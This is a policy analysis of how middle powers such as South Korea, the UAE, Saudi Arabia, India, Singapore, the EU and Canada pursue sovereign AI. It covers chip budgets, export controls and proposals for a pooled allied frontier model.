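| | National model contest | Frontier project |
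|---|---|---|
| Aim | At first 95% of the leading models' performance, now use in industry and public services | A model comparable to China's best open models |
| Chips | About 1,000 Nvidia chips per company | 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips |
| Form of support | Loan of computing power | Government investment in return for shares |
| Next step | Two finalists, expected in February 2027 | Start planned for March 2027 |

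*Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion of the project's 4.7 trillion won would go on Nvidia chips and the other 800 billion on training data. More than four-fifths of the public money for Korea's most ambitious sovereign model would therefore buy American-designed hardware. The cost is nearly $290,000 a chip, presumably including servers and networking.

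Private investors would also have to contribute. At a parliamentary hearing on 23 October, an opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won (about $12 billion), including 11 trillion from private investors, and worried that one company might end up with a state-backed monopoly. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that he had feared that complaint, so he had dropped an earlier plan to give the work to the contest's two winners and would hold a new open competition instead (서 2026, *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐"*). The total is roughly a fortieth of what Stargate's backers announced.

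The project had not yet received its money in early December. Edaily's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026) reported that the 4.7 trillion won would come through a new Future Response Fund. *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과* (박, 2026) reported that the National Assembly cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won when it passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. The fund also pays for many other things, so the cut may not have affected the frontier project.

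The June cut-off probably made the project easier to justify, but it doesn't seem to have started it. At the October hearing, the lawmaker asked about a draft budget that the science ministry had sent to the finance authorities on 29 May, two weeks before Washington's order. Ryu and Bae both said the competition changed with Claude Mythos itself, which Anthropic had previewed in April. Officials talked about the threat to cybersecurity and the size of their rivals' spending.

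The Korean experts interviewed in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) doubted that two tracks made sense. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expected companies and public bodies to prefer a successful frontier model, leaving little reason to continue the older project. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University pointed out that the first contest had also begun as an attempt to reach the frontier. "Today's frontier and next year's frontier are different," he said, and the government should explain its goal and how long it expects to take.

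South Korea needs Nvidia's processors, but it has a stronger bargaining position than Britain because Nvidia also needs Korean memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make the advanced memory that AI chips require, and both signed preliminary agreements with OpenAI in October 2025 to supply Stargate. Later that month, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and Korean companies.

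### The Gulf states

The United Arab Emirates began by building its own models. In 2023 a government research institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon, an open-weight model that for a while topped a popular ranking of open models. Falcon showed that a small, rich country could produce a respectable model, but it did not keep the UAE near the frontier. The country's largest AI investments have since gone into data centres.

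That plays to its strengths, which are cheap electricity and a great deal of public wealth. Chatham House cites a commitment to invest $200 billion in AI infrastructure. Both the United States and China courted the UAE, and it moved closer to the United States. In return it got Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi and OpenAI's first Stargate site abroad. (A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.)

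In return for the chips, the UAE promised under the May 2025 agreement to align its national security rules with American ones, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. That November, the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. Washington can therefore slow the Abu Dhabi site by approving fewer chips.

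Chatham House describes Stargate UAE as dependent on the United States, Nvidia and OpenAI, and it would plainly not count as sovereign AI under the strict definition, which requires control over every layer. The Emiratis seem to be trying instead to make themselves hard to leave out. A country that hosts a large share of OpenAI's computing power would be expensive to cut off, and the UAE's fund MGX also owns part of the American Stargate. This is a decent strategy if American officials think commercially, but a weaker one if they decide that a model is too dangerous to run in the Gulf.

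Saudi Arabia has kept more options open. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, buys American chips and develops Arabic models, and the kingdom aims to attract at least $20 billion of investment under its national strategy. The Chinese company Huawei supplies cloud services to the Saudi government. Chatham House calls this combination a puzzle, because Saudi Arabia promotes its programme as independent of both the United States and China but relies heavily on Chinese infrastructure.

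It makes more sense as a bargaining position, since a customer with two suppliers can use each one's offer to seek better terms from the other. But it is risky because American officials worry about advanced chips being close to Huawei's equipment. The UAE signed November's San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology, but Saudi Arabia did not.

### India and Singapore

India wants AI that works in its own languages and helps to run public services, especially in health care and agriculture. It can build on Aadhaar, its existing digital identity system. In 2024 the government approved the $1.25 billion IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power for Indian developers, and in 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model. A farmer who speaks only Marathi may find a modest model that works in Marathi more useful than a more capable one that doesn't.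 This narrow aim is much easier to meet than South Korea's, because it doesn't get harder each time an American company releases a better model.

Singapore spends far less and relies more on foreign models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Recent versions start from foreign open-weight models, including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, and add regional training. The developers get most of a model's ability for free, so they pay only for the regional training that nobody else would supply.

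Singapore can also switch between American and Chinese base models as one or the other improves. Google and Alibaba cannot recall weights that Singapore has already downloaded, but either could stop publishing new ones. SEA-LION would then gradually fall behind unless another company filled the gap.

### Is any of them trying to build AGI?

Before South Korea announced its frontier project, Chatham House concluded that only the United States and China were seeking to dominate frontier AI. It expected middle powers to prepare for AGI and specialise in useful niches.

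South Korea is the only possible exception among the seven. Its science ministry has something called an AGI project, and in August was considering how to connect it with the frontier plan. But at a press briefing in Seoul on 2 October, Ryu said it was unrealistic to try to compete on equal terms with America's richest companies, as 안 (2026) reported in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것"*. He thought Korea could aim for a model comparable to China's best open models with about 5 trillion won from the government and matching private money. He said such a model would be an asset for national security and could solve a great many problems.

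That is a plan for a good fallback. The other six are buying fallbacks too, or local services, or a place in the American supply chain, and they would be left with quite different things if American companies withdrew their best models:

| Government | Main purpose of its national effort | What it could still run |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Defence, and a stronger AI industry | Open-weight models on public supercomputers |
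| Japan | Productivity and industry | Japanese models, several of them developed with GENIAC support |
| South Korea | Insurance and industry | Several Korean general-purpose models, and a stronger one if the frontier project works |
| UAE | Bargaining power | Falcon, on whatever chips Emirati companies control |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic AI and bargaining power | Arabic models, and Chinese cloud services |
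| India | Languages and public services | Indian-language models |
| Singapore | Regional languages and public services | SEA-LION and other downloaded models |

The value of these fallbacks depends on what *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. If the gap stays small, Singapore's method protects nearly as well as South Korea's at a tiny fraction of the cost. But if it grows large, even a successful Korean model might not defend a bank against attackers using a much better one.

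South Korea's plan makes most sense if a strong model is valuable and a middle power can still afford to build one. It also makes sense if Chinese companies stop giving away their best models, because Korea would then have a team that knew how to train its own. In either case the government would have to keep paying, because its ten thousand new chips will be outdated within a few years and it will have to buy more from Nvidia.

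## Could allies reach the frontier together without the United States?

No group of allies is yet trying to build a frontier model together. Their joint programmes mostly share computing power among many users. Catching up would cost about $500 billion, according to the most detailed estimate, and most of that would go on chips whose sale the US government could block.

### What Europe and Canada are building

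European researchers have called since 2018 for a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European states built together because none could afford it alone. Some wanted a public laboratory for open research. In January 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed something closer to a rival to the American labs. It would build trustworthy general-purpose AI and cost €30–35 billion over its first three years.

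When Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the EU's AI gigafactories at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the European Commission called the programme "akin to a CERN for AI". Gigafactories are very large computing centres that start-ups, companies and researchers would share for their own projects, rather than working together on a single model. RAISE, another Commission project inspired by CERN, is a network for using AI in science that began as a €107 million pilot. Both would help European researchers, but neither is an attempt to replace OpenAI.

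The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It offered €10 billion in public funding (Associated Press, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*, 2026). Roughly half would come from Brussels and the rest from national governments, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion more from private investors (Brookings, *Middle power AI agency*, 2026). But only about €1 billion was committed, and the chips will be American (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). The Commission thinks each site needs at least €4–5 billion (Open Future, *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*, 2026), so seven would use up the whole €30 billion. The first should open around mid-2028. By comparison, five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone.

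In October 2025, the Commission also promised a Frontier AI Initiative to bring companies and researchers together on advanced models. This is closer to an attempt at independence. In *The Moonshot*, Anton Leicht (2026), a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, accuses the Commission of watering down both the initiative and the gigafactories until neither was ambitious.

France has relied more on private and foreign money. At the Paris summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of planned investment in French data centres, including €30–50 billion from the UAE. France's best hope for a strong model is the start-up Mistral, which raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, most of it from ASML. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that Mistral had released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model. Mistral has also started selling computing capacity and hosting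 other companies' models. Brookings sees Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's financing and customers as a sign of how hard it is for a European model company to remain independent.

Canada's Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, launched in December 2024, provides C$2 billion. Up to C$1 billion is for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for commercial data centres and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies pay for computing time. The government separately promised up to C$240 million to Cohere, which sells models that businesses and public bodies can run on their own machines. Cohere has since bought Aleph Alpha, Germany's best-known language-model developer. In February 2026, the Canadian and German governments launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance. The two countries now share a supplier in Cohere, but it is not close to the frontier.

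### The case for pooling

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that allies could do much better by combining their efforts. Its 29 authors include the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. The cost of running a model grows with the number of users, but the cost of training it is the same however many countries share the result. The paper projects that the most expensive training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and the largest computing cluster from $3 billion to nearly $21 billion. A group of rich countries could afford these amounts.

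The plan's proponents don't think the group would have to match American spending, since DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France got fairly close to the frontier for less money. The group could concentrate on a few promising methods, especially for reasoning and reliability, and recruit researchers who had moved abroad. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure makes recruitment look easier than it would be, because it includes people who left for California years ago and may have large stakes in the companies they would be asked to leave.

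Computing power is a bigger problem. In October 2025, the United States had AI chips equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100s, China had 231,000 and the other six G7 countries had 79,000 combined, according to a chart in Abecassis and colleagues. The numbers come from Epoch AI's database of known clusters, which misses many chips, so the ratios are more useful than the totals. Carnegie's newer comparison of Europe's data centres with a single site in Indiana also shows the United States ahead.

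The chart also gives allies little reason to expect that contributing chips to a US-led project would gain them much influence over it. Adding everything the other G7 countries had would have increased the American total by about 7%.

### Where the $500 billion would go

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* in June 2026, just after Washington cut off Fable 5. He thinks some readers will treat it as a plan and others as proof that the plan could never work. He himself doubts that any government would pay. His estimates for a four-year project are as follows:

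| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, installed in data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Keeping political support | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the coalition's existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting chips and taking over public supercomputers until the new data centres open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
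| Access to foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The chips cost so much because the final training run is only a small part of the work. Developers also need computing power for failed experiments, later rounds of training, and the AI agents that now write much of their code. Leicht assumes the project would need about as much computing power as one major American lab has already scheduled.

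His staff would include seven founders, each with a pay package worth hundreds of millions of dollars, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 technical workers. He allows $10 billion for the senior researchers, although his salary figures add up to only $3–5 billion. He calls the $80 billion for political support "a package of bribes", which would pay for things like cheaper electricity for industry and compensation for regions that host data centres.

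Leicht warns that his hardware figures could be off by a lot. They work out at under $100,000 per chip, including the data centre, while South Korea has budgeted nearly $290,000 per chip for its own frontier project. South Korea is buying a newer and more powerful generation of chips, so the prices aren't directly comparable, but the comparison gives no reason to think Leicht's figures are too high.

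Three million chips is about 38 times what the chart shows for the G7 without America, and each one is more powerful than an H100. Even seven gigafactories with 100,000 chips each, the size that Abecassis and colleagues expected, would hold less than a quarter of that number.

The two plans are far apart on cost partly because they count different things. The *Blueprint* gives figures for one training run or one cluster, and acknowledges in a note that a leading lab may pay for several in a year. Another reason is a disagreement about whether clever methods can replace computing power. Abecassis and colleagues think they can, at least partly. Leicht replies that if a better method exists, an American lab with more chips and researchers will probably find it first. The examples Abecassis and colleagues give, DeepSeek and Mistral, support Leicht's view, since they describe both as comparable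 to the frontier but below it.

Abecassis and colleagues also disagree with Leicht about what members would have if the project failed to reach the frontier. They think members would still have skilled people, good data and useful data centres, while Leicht thinks they would have an expensive company in second place.

The allies could find the money. Spread over four years, it is roughly half a percent of the combined annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. Getting the US government to let them spend it on Nvidia chips would be harder.

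### Could allies deter a chip ban?

Leicht considers the EU, Canada and Australia the most likely founding members. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doesn't think they can be relied on to join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Washington could also tempt them away one at a time with data-centre investment and exemptions from export controls. To discourage defections, he would have members commit most of their money and infrastructure in advance, in a form they couldn't withdraw.

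Leicht would protect the project's chip supply by threatening retaliation. If the United States stopped selling chips to the project, the coalition would stop supplying things that American AI needs, starting with ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips. Nvidia would lose sales and might lose supplies too, so it would press Washington to back down. The coalition would be asking only to keep buying chips, and Leicht is betting that American officials would think the project too far behind to be worth a fight.

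This could work for a while, but the threat would be much stronger with South Korea's memory chips and Japan's chipmaking equipment, and he expects both countries to stay out. The coalition would also be hurt sooner, because its project cannot start without chips, while chip factories can keep using the ASML machines they already have, at least until the machines need servicing.

In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj replies to Leicht that ASML's monopoly gave the Netherlands almost no leverage in export-control negotiations and attracted more American pressure. Washington could retaliate through defence, finance or trade. The reply suggests that allies combine all their chokepoints and first use them to bargain for access to American models. If the coalition fell apart, they would find out without spending $500 billion. That order is sensible, though the United States could still get members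 to leave one by one.

Brookings opposes using chokepoints as threats at all, arguing that this would invite the confrontation allies want to avoid. It also reports that in August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter telling countries they could not combine Pax Silica membership with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The letter seemed aimed at a Chinese-led organisation, but its wording could cover a project like Leicht's, and the EU and Australia both belong to Pax Silica. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

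### Is second place worth having?

A cheaper option is a fast-follower, a developer that stays a fairly steady number of months behind the frontier. Leicht thinks allies don't need worse models of their own as long as they can buy American ones, and that a worse model won't protect anyone if Washington withholds the best models because they have become decisive.

Leicht adds that following will get harder once the leading models are closed to outsiders, because followers learn by using those models and sometimes by training their own on the answers, a technique called distillation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation with a podcast, he said that a follower that did all its own research would spend nearly as much as a leader and arrive later.

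But an ally may lose access only briefly or in part. The June cut-off lasted 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*), and Anthropic's older models stayed available. A national fallback would have been much more valuable if Washington had withdrawn those too. An ally may also lose access only for certain purposes. The licence for Meta's Llama models, for example, forbids most military uses.

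A fallback also helps in negotiations. Leicht accepts that Chinese open models weaken American developers' bargaining position a little, and that a domestic follower company is useful for work with sensitive data. He would encourage such companies through ordinary economic policy, but he doesn't want a grand international project to aim only to be a follower.

An ally could simply download an open model. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. In October Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Abecassis and colleagues had reported a three-month lag on some capabilities a year earlier, so open models don't seem to be falling further behind.

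These figures exclude the stronger models that American labs keep to themselves, which are the ones Leicht is worried about. Still, the figures weaken his claim that a fast-follower is useless. A model three to six months old protects an ally well against a short interruption or a bad contract, but poorly against being shut out of AGI for years. Most allies can get this protection without training a model themselves, as long as Chinese and American companies keep giving such models away.

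### How much depends on the frontier?

Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues argue that the right strategy depends on how fast AI improves and how large the frontier premium is. They describe four scenarios, which combine fast or slow progress with a large or small premium.

Chokepoint World is the scenario with fast progress and a large premium. In it, huge amounts of computing power keep producing better models, labs learn to prevent distillation, and Washington restricts the best systems. Allies do best there if they control something the American AI industry needs.

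The names of the other three scenarios suggest milder problems. Tiered Access fits a large premium and slow progress, which would give governments time to negotiate who may use what. In Transform or Die, good models would be widely available but would improve so fast that countries slow to reorganise around them would fall behind. Adopt for Advantage suits slow progress and a small premium, where those who use AI best would win.

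Leicht's project makes sense only in Chokepoint World, which is also where Washington would try hardest to stop it.

Models could still be expensive to build even if the premium were small. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes a future called Brent Crude AI, in which models are as interchangeable as oil but only enormous companies can afford to produce them. An ally could then switch suppliers easily and would have little reason to build its own model.

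Governments have to choose before they know which world they are in. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) offers them four paths:

- **Specialise** in something others need, as the Netherlands has with ASML.
- **Align** with one superpower in return for access, as the UAE has with the United States.
- **Share** the cost of AI with other countries, as EU members do.
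- **Hedge** by combining several foreign suppliers with some national capacity, as Japan and Singapore do.

Chatham House says sharing will not make the EU a frontier leader, though it could make individual members harder to isolate or bully. Specialising looks like the safest choice across the Carnegie scenarios, since a chokepoint is valuable in almost all of them. But few countries have one, and nobody knows which parts of the supply chain will matter in the 2030s.

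Brookings suggests a narrower kind of sharing, which it calls modular sovereignty. Allies would pool only what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and some datasets, and each country would keep control of its own applications. The allies would concentrate on robots, factories and critical infrastructure, where American companies are less dominant and buyers may reject a Chinese supplier on security grounds.

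Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors, could be the starting point for a joint effort. It is building models for robotics and plans to use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings wants governments to guarantee customers for such projects by committing part of their normal purchasing. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year, so even 1% would be twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Brookings expects the joint effort to need several hundred billion dollars over several years, so it would not be a cheap alternative to Leicht's project.

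### Working with the American labs

Leicht's preferred strategy is for US allies to make the American labs need them. In February he and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, argued that middle powers should compete at putting frontier AI to use in government and industry, which they call the race middle powers can win (Leicht and Ball 2026, *The Race Worth Winning*).

He told 80,000 Hours that a country could help a lab build a large data centre within about two years, and in return the lab would promise the country's companies the same models as the American commercial market. He said that if Washington then tried to restrict exports, the lab would lobby against the restriction to protect its contract and a lot of expensive hardware. Forethought makes a similar case for building data centres and adds that allies could buy shares in the labs.

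No deal of this kind existed when Leicht gave the interview, and the closest examples are discouraging. He says that American negotiators brought food standards into a technology agreement with Britain, and that OpenAI went back on its part of Stargate UK, citing copyright and energy prices. He also admits that commercial access wouldn't guarantee a government the most sensitive models. To get those, an ally would have to meet American security standards, probably including limits on ties with China.

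Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks the whole approach would weaken Europe. *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) responds to a later essay in which Leicht proposed combining American models with European industrial data and expertise. Caffarra asks who would control the result. She argues that Europe already depends on American cloud companies and that the proposal would extend this dependence into its factories. She wants Europe to build its own technology stack, from computing power upwards.

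Brookings describes how that dependence could grow as a factory's data builds up in one supplier's system and its workers learn to use that system. This supports Caffarra's argument about profits and control, because losing the model would hurt a factory more than losing one factory would hurt the lab.

Her alternative is less convincing if the frontier premium is large, because a European stack with its own frontier model would face all the costs Leicht lists. She doubts that most of the value lies in frontier models. If she is right, European companies could build on cheaper models and keep more of the profits.

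Better contracts could deal with part of her objection. Chatham House recommends that governments require different suppliers' systems to work together, so that customers can switch. It also recommends that countries aligning with a superpower get written terms on when the superpower may suspend access. An ally offering to host a data centre would have the best chance of getting such terms before construction starts.
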